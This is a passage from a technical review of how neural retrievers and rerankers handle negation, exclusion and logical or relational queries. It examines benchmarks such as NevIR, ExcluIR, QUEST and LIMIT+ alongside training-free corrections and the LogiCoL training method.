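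A retriever can rank the wanted document above the excluded one and still count as violating the exclusion, because a list of five results has room for both. To avoid a violation, it has to rank the excluded document, which is closely related to the query, below documents that are barely related to it. A violation matters if a chatbot reads all five results, but less if a person opens only the first.

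### What fine-tuning buys and what it costs

After fine-tuning on NevIR's 948 training pairs, a dense retriever and ColBERT each got about 50% of the test pairs right, and the reranker MonoT5-base got over 70%. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to rank documents, and it scored about the same as MonoT5.

The dense retriever got worse at ordinary search as it improved on negation. The measure of ordinary search was MRR@10 on MS MARCO, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, averaged over all queries. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment. The dense retriever got 12% of NevIR pairs right after one pass through the training data, 51% after six and 52% after twenty, while its MRR@10 fell from 0.35 to 0.17 and then to 0.06. ColBERT learned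 more slowly, reaching 45% after twenty passes, but its MRR@10 only fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

Late interaction also kept its ordinary search ability after training on LIMIT-style data, while a single-vector model lost much of its own. This gives the capacity view a little more support, though training on negation alone is an extreme way to train. Stopping earlier helps. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the version of the dense model with the best average of NevIR accuracy and MRR@10, it still got 48.9% of NevIR pairs right and its MRR@10 was 0.20.

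More seriously, training on NevIR did not improve the dense retriever, ColBERT or Mistral on ExcluIR, and training on ExcluIR did not improve them on NevIR. Only MonoT5 improved on each benchmark after training on the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute this to its size and to its processing the query and document together. But Mistral also processes them together and is about thirty times larger, so neither property can be enough.

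The poor transfer could come from a shortcut in which the encoder learns one coordinate for "contains a negation", positive when a text has one and negative when it does not. In the nickel example, this coordinate would match the query with "did not" to the paragraph with "except", and the other query to the other paragraph. It would work for such pairs on any topic, but it would not help with the film query, because neither the article on *Endgame* nor the articles on other films contain a relevant negation. For that query, the encoder has to reverse the sign of one particular topic in the query, as in the earlier vitamin D example.

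*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something like this shared coordinate in models that match texts with images. Adding "not" to a concept moved the text's vector by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The shift alone ranked images without the concept above images with it about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. So these encoders register "not". But if the shift were exactly the same for every concept, it would add the same amount to an image's score whether the text was "not a dog" or "not a car", so it could not exclude dogs in particular. Text retrievers may behave differently, and the fine-tuning experiments did not check for this shortcut.

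### Kinds of negation

Petcu and colleagues argue that researchers have oversimplified negation by treating it as something a text either has or lacks. They draw on logic and linguistics to classify negation by how a sentence expresses it.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | A separate word such as "no" or "not" | Films that do not feature Tom Hanks |
| Exceptor | A word that removes items from a set | Tom Hanks films besides *Forrest Gump* |
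| Quantifier | Claims about "all", "some" or "none" that conflict | A query about all Tom Hanks films, and a text on some films without Tom Hanks |
| Affixal | A prefix or suffix | Films with unhappy endings |
| Implicit | A word with a negative meaning | Films that failed to meet expectations |
| Contrasting | Two words that are opposites | A scene with fast running, and one with slow running |

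Most of these types set up two conflicting claims, but exceptors subtract items from a set. Petcu and colleagues tested 20 systems on pairs that GPT-4o mini had written for each type. Exceptors were by far the hardest, and their results differed significantly from those of all the other types.

They also used a language model to classify the existing benchmarks. Of 225 NevIR pairs, 79 were sentential, 54 affixal and 44 implicit, and only a few belonged to the other types. In ExcluIR, more than 81% of the queries were classified as exclusions, and many of the rest were exclusions phrased differently, for example with "while avoiding any mention of". The two benchmarks therefore contain mostly different kinds of negation, which makes the failed transfer between them less surprising. The failure still counts against the idea that a few hundred examples can teach a retriever what negation means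 in general.

Training on a balanced mix of negation types made learning faster but barely raised the final score. Petcu and colleagues combined their own examples with NevIR's, keeping the total about the size of NevIR's training set. After six passes, ColBERT got 40% of NevIR's test pairs right with the mixed data and 24% with NevIR alone. After twenty passes, the scores were 48% and 45%. The dense retriever got 36% with the mixed data and 12% with NevIR alone after the first pass, but the mixed data gave no advantage by the end, and the retriever's MRR@10 on MS MARCO dropped to 0.01.

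The new examples transfer to NevIR to some degree, since the dense retriever got 40% of NevIR pairs right after training only on them. This transfer is much easier than the step to ExcluIR because the new examples copy NevIR's format of two queries and two contrasting documents. Their labels are also doubtful, as people who ranked the new pairs agreed with the intended answers for both queries only about 66% of the time.

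### Negation among other logical operators

*BOOLQUESTIONS* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is one of two further benchmarks that compare "not" with "and" and "or". It has 2,409 questions written by GPT-4, such as "What causes upper abdomen pain but is unrelated to liver issues?" On the Wikipedia questions, the best dense retriever, GTE-Qwen2 7B, had an MRR@10 of 0.83 for "or", 0.76 for "and" and 0.52 for "not". Its NegRecall@10 for "not", the share of passages labelled as wrong for a question that still appear in the top ten, was 89%.

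The weakest retriever had a much better NegRecall@10 for "not" (32%), but only because it was bad at finding anything on the topic, with an MRR@10 of 0.18. A low rate of wrongly returned passages therefore means little unless the retriever also returns the right ones.

*ComLQ* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers more complicated combinations, with 2,909 queries over 11,251 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o wrote the queries, and annotators checked them. Each query fits one of 14 patterns built from "and", "or", "not" and steps from one entity to a related one. For example, "Which actor starred in a film directed by Steven Spielberg but not an American?" goes from the director to the films to the actors, combines two conditions and negates one. Five of the patterns, with about a third of the queries, include a negation.

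To measure how often a system ignores the negation, they count the passages $V$ among the first $K$ results that violate it. Their score, Log-Scaled Negation Consistency or LSNC@K, simplifies to

$$\text{LSNC@}K=1-\frac{\log(V+1)}{\log(K+1)}$$

With nine results, LSNC@K is 1 if no passage violates the negation, 0.70 if one does, 0.30 if four do and 0 if all nine do. The first violation lowers the score by 0.30 and the ninth by less than 0.05. The position of a violation doesn't affect the score. Nine irrelevant passages would score 1 if none violated the negation, so LSNC@K needs to be used with a measure of relevance.

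None of the eight systems had been trained on ComLQ. Their LSNC@100 scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 across the five patterns with negation. By the metric's formula, those two scores correspond to 34 and 16 violating passages in a list of 100, respectively. Neg
ation also lowered NDCG@10. On queries with two conditions, negating one condition reduced the dense retriever Contriever's score from 60.7 to 36.9. BM25's score fell slightly more, from 63.5 to 39.3.

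Four of the systems had GPT-4o rewrite the query first, usually as a draft answer, but this did not solve the problem. All four rewrites of the Spielberg question still contained the word "American", which Xu and colleagues believe pulled in passages about American actors. The dense models tested were small or several years old, so the scores probably understate what current retrievers can do. The drop for BM25 will not change, because its formula has no way to account for "not".

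### Corrections that need no training

If the excluded topic raises the score of unwanted documents, one can try to subtract its effect. Kim and colleagues have a language model name the excluded part of the query, such as "Dayton International Airport" in a search for another airport's location. The retriever scores every document $d$ against both the full query $q$ and this excluded phrase $q_{\text{trap}}$, and ranks by

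$$S(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty and both scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the unwanted document scores 0.90 for the query and 1.0 for the excluded phrase, while a barely related one scores 0.72 and 0.20. With $\beta=0.2$, their totals are 0.70 and 0.68, so the unwanted document stays ahead. With $\beta=0.3$ they are 0.60 and 0.66, and it drops behind.

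On ExcluIR, setting the penalty $\beta$ to 0.3 cut the share of queries with the unwanted document in the top five from 89% to 54% for OpenAI's larger model, and from 73% to 39% for the smaller Qwen model. Recall@5 fell by less than one point for both. Raising $\beta$ to 1 cut violations to about 3%, but average recall fell to between 78% and 84%. The penalty also lowers the scores of wanted documents that mention the excluded thing in passing, such as a film page that lists an excluded actor in the cast.

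Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DEO*, change the query vector instead of the scores. A language model writes several short queries for what the user wants and several for what the user does not want. Starting from the original query vector $e_o$, an optimiser then looks for a vector $u$ that is close to the wanted queries $p_i$ and far from the unwanted queries $n_j$, by minimising

$$\lambda_p\frac1K\sum_i\|u-p_i\|^2-\lambda_n\frac1M\sum_j\|u-n_j\|^2+\lambda_o\|u-e_o\|^2$$

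The last term keeps $u$ from drifting too far from the original. For text, $\lambda_p=\lambda_n=1$ and $\lambda_o=0.2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum at $u=e_o+5(\bar p-\bar n)$, where $\bar p$ and $\bar n$ are the averages of the wanted and unwanted queries. The optimiser takes only 20 steps, so it may stop short of this point, but it still moves $u$ in this direction. As in E-SENS, the method subtracts similarity to the unwanted topic, and it also adds similarity to the wanted one.

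With the embedding model BGE-M3, this raised NDCG@10 from 0.725 to 0.795 on NegConstraint, a set of exclusion queries. On NevIR, the share of correct pairs rose only from 26.7% to 29.3%. Subtraction works when the wanted and unwanted documents cover different topics. Both nickel paragraphs cover the same countries, metals and dates, so moving the query towards or away from any of these topics changes their scores by nearly the same amount.

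### From two documents to a large collection

NevIR is a good test of negation because its paired documents are nearly identical, so a retriever can't use topic, length or style to choose between them. It is a poor guide to how often a search engine will fail its users, because most collections rarely contain a paragraph and its exact opposite. When they do, a dense retriever will probably return both, and a reranker can then put them in the right order. Weller and colleagues accept that current first-stage retrievers may be good enough for this, and they did not measure recall because NevIR has no large collection to search.

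In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite one claim in each of about 63,000 documents to contradict the original, for example by changing "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated". They added the rewritten documents to the real collections and searched for the original topics. Qwen3 Embedding 8B scored the original above the rewritten version in 56% of pairs, and a recent Jina model did so in 52%. BM25 did so in 69%, and in 84% when the edit was tiny.

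Abrishamchian and colleagues take this to mean that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. Its scores do differ more, but the queries name only a topic, not either version of the claim, so there is no reason to rank the original higher. BM25's preference may reflect query words that the edit removed or a slight change in length. The result for the dense retrievers is more informative. Their scores for the two versions typically differed by about 0.01, so a document and its contradiction rank close together, and whatever reads the results next has to detect the conflict.

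Missing an exclusion does more harm when the exclusion covers more documents. Each ExcluIR query excludes a single document, which takes up at most one place in the results. But suppose a user asks for the benefits of vitamin D other than bone health, and a medical collection has 40 articles on vitamin D and bone health and five on its other benefits. If the retriever ranks the bone articles first because the query mentions bones, the first 20 results contain nothing the user wants, and even a perfect reranker can't help by reordering them.

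## Do better scores on AND, OR and NOT queries show better logic?

The best dense retrievers now find about twice as many answers as BM25 on QUEST, the main benchmark for queries that combine conditions. They could have achieved this by getting better at recognising each condition in a document's text, without getting better at logic.

### Queries built from Wikipedia categories

Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) built the *QUEST* queries by joining up to three Wikipedia category names, such as "Birds of Colombia", with seven templates, including "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B". Crowdworkers then rephrased the results as natural requests, such as "shorebirds that are not sandpipers". Other workers checked the wording, and the team dropped about 11% of the queries. The final set has 3,357 queries about films, books, plants and animals, each with up to 20 answers among 325,505 Wikipedia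 pages.

The pages do not include their category names, so a system has to infer each page's categories from its text. One answer to "Supernatural horror films set in Nevada" is *Willy's Wonderland*. The film's page describes it as an action comedy horror film, mentions a "haunted" entertainment center, and names Nevada only in the plot summary.

The rules for choosing categories make the connectives matter. For "A but not B", category A must have more than 50 members, and at most 20 may remain after removing B. At least 60% of A therefore also belongs to B, so if a system ignores "but not B" and returns all of A, at most 39% of its results are correct.

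Malaviya and colleagues also limited how large the overlap could be, because Wikipedia's categories are incomplete. Suppose 80% of A belongs to B, but Wikipedia lists only 95% of B's members. Subtracting the listed members from A leaves the 20% that is outside B, plus another 4% that belongs to B but isn't listed. About one answer in six would be wrong.

The best dense retriever trained on QUEST placed 47.6% of the answers in its top 100 results, compared with 19.7% for BM25. It found every answer for only 14.2% of queries. A second model then selected the final answers from the top 100. Its F1 score, which combines the share of returned documents that are right with the share of answers found, was 0.28 for "A or B", 0.19 for "A but not B" and 0.09 for "A and B".

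Malaviya and colleagues warn that these templates also differ in the number of answers and the categories used. Their error analysis is more direct evidence that the retriever has trouble with logic. For "A and B", 64% of the wrong documents that the retriever ranked above a right one met exactly one of the two conditions. For "A but not B", 59% of such documents had the property that the query excluded.

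Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark. The team reviewed documents its system had returned that counted as errors under the labels, and judged 28.8% of them relevant. Wikipedia's categories had omitted nearly all of these. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, rechecked the answers to 100 of the test questions in a small version of the collection. They also found missing answers, along with listed answers that the evidence did not fully support.

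### Changing only the connective

In *LogiCoL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared queries with the same conditions but different connectives. No film can answer both "films set in Libya and Tunisia" and "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". Yet a dense retriever with ordinary contrastive training gave documents similar scores for both queries, with a correlation of .88. For queries with three conditions, changing the last connective from "and" to "not" gave a correlation of .64. These correlations are illustrations, not benchmark averages, but they are consistent with the errors that Malaviya and colleagues found.

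Shen and colleagues suspected that random training batches were part of the cause, since a model can tell the answers in such a batch apart by topic. LogiCoL puts logically related queries in the same batch, such as "orchids of Malaysia", "orchids of Malaysia and Thailand" and "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand". Only 4% of QUEST's queries shared a condition with another query, so the team generated more related queries and had a language model phrase them naturally. The extended benchmark, QUEST+Variants, has 11,854 test queries.

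LogiCoL also adds two penalties to the usual contrastive loss. One applies to pairs of queries that can have no answer in common. It turns each query's cosine scores for the documents in the batch into shares that add up to 1, then measures how far apart the two sets of shares are with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For two such queries with shares $\mathbf{s}_1$ and $\mathbf{s}_2$, the penalty is

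$$L_E=\max\left(\gamma_e-\mathrm{SymKL}(\mathbf{s}_1,\mathbf{s}_2),\,0\right)$$

with a margin $\gamma_e$ of 0.2. Take the queries "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" and "orchids of Thailand", and a batch with two pages, one on an orchid found only in Malaysia and one on an orchid found in both countries. If both queries score both pages 0.80, the divergence is 0 and the penalty is 0.2. If the exclusion query scores them 0.80 and 0.16 and the other query scores them 0.16 and 0.80, the shares are 65% and 35% for one query and the reverse for the other. The divergence is then about 0.2, and the penalty nearly disappears. It would disappear just the same if each query favoured the wrong page, so the model still has to learn from the contrastive loss which page belongs to which query.

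The other penalty covers subsets. Every orchid of Malaysia and Thailand is an orchid of Malaysia, so a document relevant to the narrow query $q_1$ must also be relevant to the broad query $q_2$. To apply this rule to scores between 0 and 1, Shen and colleagues use a t-norm, a version of "and" for statements that are true to a degree. The product t-norm multiplies the degrees. Under it, "if $x$ then $y$" is true to the largest degree that does not exceed $y$ when multiplied by $x$, which is $y/x$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Taking the negative logarithm and adding a margin $\gamma_s$ gives

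$$L_S=\sum_d\max\left(\log s(q_1,d)-\log s(q_2,d)+\gamma_s,\,0\right)$$

If a page scores 0.8 for the narrow query and 0.6 for the broad one, the rule holds to degree 0.75. The penalty is 0.29 without a margin and 0.49 with a margin of 0.2. With that margin, the page would need to score 0.98 for the broad query to remove the penalty. Both penalties have a weight of 0.1 in the total loss, so they encourage the model to follow the rule but don't guarantee that it will.

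After this training, the correlations in the two examples fell from .88 to .13 and from .64 to −.29. Retrieval improved less. The table shows Recall@100 on QUEST, in percent, for four encoders of about 110 million parameters.

| Encoder | Before training on QUEST | After ordinary contrastive training | After LogiCoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 13.5 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| GTE | 31.8 | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Contriever | 13.6 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
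| E5 | 31.0 | 40.0 | 42.1 |

Ordinary training added 8 to 24 points, and LogiCoL added another 1 to 2. But for three of the four encoders, LogiCoL slightly lowered the share of queries with a correct document ranked first.

Malaviya and colleagues had trained two dense retrievers two years earlier, and the smaller one reached 45.5% with no special treatment of logic. Like GTR, it builds on the language model T5, but it was trained in batches of 512 queries, while Shen and colleagues used at most 32. Larger batches supply more negative examples, and these may have improved scores more than the logical penalties did.

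### The same retrievers on arbitrary likes

Degenhart and colleagues ran 13 retrieval systems on the same benchmarks to test whether good scores on QUEST come from applying the query's conditions or from recognising related topics and facts. Recognition could raise scores because Wikipedia categories often occur together, and a model may have learned in its original training that a film is Italian or that a bird lives in Peru.

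They therefore built LIMIT+ from the 50,000 invented people in LIMIT, whose profiles list arbitrary things they like. It has 100 queries for each of QUEST's seven templates. One query is "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" A program computes the right answers from the lists, so the labels don't depend on human judgment.

The table shows Recall@100. LogiCoL here is the E5 encoder after training on QUEST+Variants. None of the other systems was trained on these benchmarks.

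| System | Type | QUEST | QUEST+Variants | LIMIT (one like) | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 0.197 | 0.093 | 0.964 | 0.837 |
| Search-R1 | Language model that rewrites queries for BM25 | 0.228 | 0.110 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| SPLADE | Learned word weights | 0.393 | 0.186 | 0.810 | 0.614 |
| Set-Comp LSR | Set operations on SPLADE weights | 0.289 | 0.180 | 0.810 | 0.368 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Late interaction | 0.294 | 0.150 | 0.930 | 0.733 |
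| Promptriever | Single vector | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Contriever | Single vector | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| E5 | Single vector | 0.318 | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| E5-Mistral | Single vector | 0.336 | 0.170 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| ReasonIR | Single vector, trained on reasoning questions | 0.364 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | Single vector | 0.384 | 0.196 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
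| GritLM | Single vector | 0.419 | 0.211 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| LogiCoL | Single vector, trained on set queries | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

The order of the systems nearly reverses between QUEST and LIMIT+. LogiCoL falls from joint first to last, and BM25 rises from near the bottom to first. Degenhart and colleagues conclude that much of the progress on QUEST comes from learned associations between topics rather than from applying the conditions in the queries.

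Their summary overstates the contrast. It gives BM25's LIMIT+ score as about 0.96, but that is its score on queries about a single like, and it scored 0.84 on the combined queries. The summary also puts every single-vector model below 0.10 on LIMIT+, but the table lists Contriever at 0.112 and ReasonIR at 0.130. Results on LIMIT also vary a lot between research teams. GTE-ModernColBERT scored 0.548 in the original test by Weller and colleagues but 0.930 in a test by Degenhart and colleagues, who suggest that differences in data handling and scoring explain the gap.

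The lower scores on QUEST+Variants are also hard to interpret because many of the added queries have hundreds of answers, too many to fit in a list of 100. Degenhart and colleagues see the lower scores as a sign that systems are sensitive to how a query expresses its conditions.

### Results by template and number of conditions

On QUEST, most systems did best on single categories and "or" queries and worst on "and" and "not". GritLM's NDCG@20 fell from about 0.35 with one condition to about 0.13 with three. On LIMIT+, BM25's scores fell gradually with each added condition, while the single-vector models' scores fell to nearly zero with two or three.

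"Or" is the easiest operator for a system that can't process logic. A query vector that mixes two topics lies fairly close to documents about either one, and those are the documents an "or" query should return. Shen and colleagues accordingly describe ordinary dense retrievers as treating every connective as "or".

Set-Comp LSR, which edits a query's word weights, did best on exclusions. It scored 0.19 on QUEST's "A but not B" queries and 0.37 on those in LIMIT+, while the unedited SPLADE weights scored 0.10 and 0.17. But its rule for "and" failed on LIMIT+, where it scored 0.09 on queries with two likes and 0.01 on queries with three. On QUEST's "and" queries, LogiCoL scored 0.12 with two conditions and 0.13 with three, while Set-Comp LSR scored 0.06 and 0.02.

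### Why BM25 can win without logic

BM25 almost entirely ignores connectives, so it ranks people in almost the same order whether the query says "A and B", "A or B" or "A but not B". If someone repeated Shen and colleagues' test on BM25, the correlation would be close to 1, which is worse than the .88 they found for a dense retriever. Yet BM25 comes first on LIMIT+, the benchmark that is supposed to expose this defect.

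As on LIMIT, BM25 benefits from the wording that queries and profiles share. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (Bracher, 2026) added profiles to LIMIT that shared words with the correct ones but had a different meaning, and BM25's Recall@2 fell from 0.86 to 0.21. BM25 also needs no special rule to rank well for "and", because a profile with both likes gets points for each and ranks above profiles with only one.

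Ignoring exclusions barely lowers the score, because they exclude almost nobody. Each person has fewer than 50 of about 1,850 possible likes, so a randomly chosen like applies to at most 2.7% of people. If 150 people like both A and B, about four of them will also like C. A system that ignores "but not C" and returns all 150 still gets about 97% of its results right, whereas with the same mistake on QUEST's "A but not B" queries, at most 39% of the results are right. The mistake affects recall even less, because recall doesn't count wrong results.

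The sizes of the answer sets matter here, and one of the two averages that Degenhart and colleagues report for exclusions looks wrong. They give 1 person for "A but not B" and 128.3 for "A and B but not C". The longer query has far more answers mostly because of how Weller and colleagues built the profiles. They gave each of the 1,000 likes in LIMIT's queries to exactly two people and filled the remaining places with the other 850 or so likes, so each of those 850 must belong to about 2,800 people.

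LIMIT+ includes only queries with 1 to 200 answers. In "A but not B", A can't be a common like, because thousands of people would remain after excluding B. It must be one of the rare likes that only two people share, and a random B applies to either of them in only about one query in twenty, so these queries should average just under 2 answers. An average of exactly 1 would require B to remove one of the two people every time, which wouldn't happen if B were chosen at random, so the figure may be an error.

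For "A and B but not C", about 155 people like both A and B when both are common likes, and nearly all of them remain after removing those who like C. The reported average of 128.3 answers is plausible if a few queries with only one answer also passed the filter.

These sizes also explain much of BM25's drop from 0.96 to 0.84. When a query has 155 right answers, a list of 100 results can contain at most 65% of them. "A and B" queries should have just as many right answers, so a perfect system would average about 0.9 over the seven templates. BM25's 0.84 is close to that, even though BM25 doesn't distinguish the connectives.

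Set-Comp LSR's gain on these exclusions can't come mainly from removing people who like B, since there are so few to remove. More likely, the edited query no longer raises the scores of the many people who like B and have nothing to do with A.

### What LogiCoL's collapse shows

LogiCoL's score of 0.017 on LIMIT+ is also a poor measure of logic. The model scores just 0.015 when the query names a single like, so it can hardly find the people who like Thin Mints, even without having to exclude the Rams fans among them. The E5 encoder it started from scored only 0.038 on single likes and 0.032 on LIMIT+, and training on QUEST roughly halved both scores.

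The other single-vector models show the same pattern. GritLM scores 0.097 on queries with one like and 0.094 on the combined queries, so adding connectives barely changes its score. These models struggle to find one item in a long list of unrelated ones, so their scores don't show whether they can tell "and" from "not" once they recognise the items.

The fall from 0.42 to 0.02 shows that training on QUEST did not produce a skill that works on any kind of text. It is weaker evidence that the QUEST scores came from remembered facts. Malaviya and colleagues tested for this by comparing results on Wikipedia pages created before and after T5's training data was collected. Their dense retriever's Recall@100 was 0.466 on the older pages and 0.171 on the newer ones. But BM25, which has no facts stored from training, fell by a larger proportion, from 0.183 to 0.050. The newer pages were also shorter,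 which left less text to match.

A fairer test of logic would use conditions the retriever already recognises individually and change only the connective. It would also need "not" to exclude enough documents that ignoring the word would ruin the results.

### Rerankers with every answer supplied

The table shows NDCG@5 scores from the reranking test by Degenhart and colleagues, in which each list held all the right documents and only ten wrong ones.

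| Reranker | QUEST | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Oss-120B | 0.889 | 0.970 |
| OrLog with Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B alone | 0.751 | 0.858 |
| MonoT5 | 0.155 | 0.033 |

Comparing the two Qwen rows gives better evidence about logic than any of the first-stage scores. The same model judges the documents in both rows, but with OrLog it judges one condition at a time, after a larger model has split the query. This raised the score on QUEST by 0.12. The model could evidently recognise many conditions that it failed to combine correctly by itself.

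High scores on LIMIT+ are less impressive than they look, because a random order scores about 0.94 on a query with 155 right documents and ten wrong ones. MonoT5's scores are suspiciously low. A random order would score at least 0.27 on any query in this test, so MonoT5 must have systematically ranked wrong documents at the top. Degenhart and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, but a technical mistake, such as sorting the scores in reverse, could have the same effect.

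They conclude that the main obstacle is finding the candidates, and the first-stage results on QUEST support this. Even for the best retrievers they tested, the top 100 results contained fewer than half of the answers.

These misses may not be due to poor logic. QUEST's rules limit A to fewer than 200 members in "A but not B" queries. A retriever that recognised every member of A but ignored the exclusion would therefore find at least half of the answers in its top 100 on average, even if it ranked A's members in random order. That would beat the 0.42 that the best systems average over all templates. So retrievers could still improve a lot on these queries just by getting better at recognising A's members.

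### How much of the progress on QUEST is logic

GritLM matches LogiCoL's 0.42 on QUEST without training on the benchmark. Most of the lead over BM25 therefore comes from a general ability to match descriptions to text, such as connecting "supernatural" with "haunted".

For the encoders that did train on QUEST, Shen and colleagues removed parts of LogiCoL to measure what each contributed. Ordinary contrastive training raised E5's Recall@100 by 9.1 points. Adding the new queries in random batches changed almost nothing, but mixing random queries with groups of related ones added 1.7 points. The two logical penalties added only 0.4. For Contriever, ordinary training added 24.4 points, the related queries and mixed batches 1.2, and the penalties 0.2. The parts specific to LogiCoL therefore account for about a fifth of E5's improvement and a twentieth of Contriever's.

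Some of that gain is also unrelated to connectives. On QUEST+Variants, averaged over the four encoders, LogiCoL beat ordinary training by 1.9 points on queries with a single condition, which have no logic to learn. It did better by 3.6 points on "and" queries and 3.3 on queries with "not", but worse by 0.6 on "or" queries. Better logic could explain the roughly 1.5 points that remain for "and" and for "not" after subtracting the single-condition gain.

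Recall probably understates what the model learned about exclusion, because recall does not penalise wrong documents. Shen and colleagues also counted how often the excluded documents ranked higher on average than the right ones. This violation rate stayed high after ordinary training, and LogiCoL cut it by more than 20% for all four encoders. The model seems to have learned something about "not" on Wikipedia topics, but that accounts for very little of the rise in QUEST scores.

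## Do embeddings follow structure or wording?

"And", "or" and "not" appear in a query as separate words, but who did what to whom depends on how the words are arranged. A retriever can therefore match every word in "the tenant sued the landlord" and still return a case in which the landlord sued the tenant.

### Cats chase dogs

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to add up the vectors of its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then get the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A system has to record which animal does the chasing as well as which animals the sentence mentions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

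One solution, which dates from 1990, is to give each word a vector $f$ and each role in the sentence a vector $r$. The tensor product $f\otimes r$ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, and the sentence is the sum of these products:

$$f_{\text{cats}}\otimes r_{\text{subject}}+f_{\text{chase}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}}+f_{\text{dogs}}\otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

Swapping the animals now changes the sum. A linear calculation can recover the word in each role as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

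Real embeddings seem to combine words with their roles, at least roughly. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, embedded sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. A formula built from word and role vectors, followed by a linear transformation, explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models, including Qwen3 Embedding 8B. Simple classifiers could also identify the subject and object from the vectors with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the vectors recorded only the set of words. However, all the sentences followed one pattern, so the classifiers may have detected a word's position rather than its part in the event, a distinction that passive sentences could test.

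Even a vector that records the roles perfectly can have a cosine that hardly reflects them. Suppose that different words have vectors at right angles, that all word and role vectors have length 1, and that the subject and object roles have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other. The cosine between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" is then

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

The shared verb contributes 1, and each animal contributes $\rho$ because it has moved to the other role. If the two roles have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 0 and the cosine is 0.33. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the cosine is 0.93. A paraphrase such as "felines pursue hounds", whose words each have a cosine of 0.8 with the originals, scores 0.80. With $\rho$ at 0.9, a search for "cats chase dogs" would rank the sentence with the opposite meaning above the paraphrase, even though the vectors contain the information needed to tell them apart.

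### How far sentence vectors behave like sums

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, measured how much of a sentence vector can be reproduced by adding up concept vectors. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four concepts, such as location, theater name and genre. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same labels, which gave 90 average vectors, one per combination of labels. For each combination, they estimated a vector for each concept from the other 89 averages, added the vectors for the concepts in that combination and compared the sum with the actual average.

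For an OpenAI embedding model, the sum and the real average had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.49 after the team shuffled the labels. The real average was among the five vectors closest to the sum in 57% of cases, compared with 4% after shuffling. SBERT, an older and smaller model, gave nearly the same results.

So these vectors behave largely like sums of what the sentences mention. The study can't show whether the remainder contains who did what to whom, because averaging many sentences blurs such details.

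### When the direction of a relation changes

*When Direction Matters* (2026) tests retrievers on relations directly, with pairs of queries that differ in the direction of a relation. As in NevIR, the benchmark for negation, a retriever has to prefer one document for one query and the other document for the reversed query. Let $\Delta_1$ be the first document's lead over the second for the original query, and $\Delta_2$ its lead for the reversed query. Two quantities then determine the result:

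$$b=\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2},\qquad r=\frac{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}{2}$$

Here $b$ is the retriever's general bias toward one of the documents, and $r$ measures how far reversing the query moves the scores in the right direction. Both rankings are correct only if $r$ is larger than $|b|$. Suppose the first document leads by 0.04 for the original query and by 0.02 for the reversed one. Then $r$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.03, so the reversal changes the scores in the right direction, but the same document still ranks first both times.

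The study measured this for GritLM and three sizes of Qwen3 Embedding. Depending on the model, $r$ was large enough in 14.2% to 25.5% of 1,200 controlled cases and in 13.5% to 32.5% of 200 more realistic ones. Random ranking would get both queries right 25% of the time. The scores moved in the right direction but not far enough in another 28.8% to 36.9% of the controlled cases and 45.5% to 58.5% of the realistic ones.

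The paper therefore identifies the general preference for one document as the main cause of failure. That explanation fits the realistic cases well. In the controlled cases, though, these ranges imply that no model's scores moved in the right direction more than 62% of the time, when chance is 50%. Much of the problem there is that the retriever does not reliably respond to the reversal correctly. A single reversal, like a NevIR pair, does not exceed what one vector can hold, though long chains of relations may.

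### Swapped roles in single sentences

Embedding models do better when the test compares a sentence with swapped roles against a paraphrase. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) turned sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, swapped two items in the graph and generated a new sentence from it. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake", and the true paraphrase was "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". Across 29 models, the swapped sentence scored at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase did in 20.8% of cases. When the new sentence added a negation instead of swapping roles, this rose to 29.2%.

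These models therefore chose correctly about four times out of five, even though the wrong sentence had more word overlap. Some swaps made the choice easier by producing nonsense, such as leaves eating a horse, which a model can reject without tracking roles.

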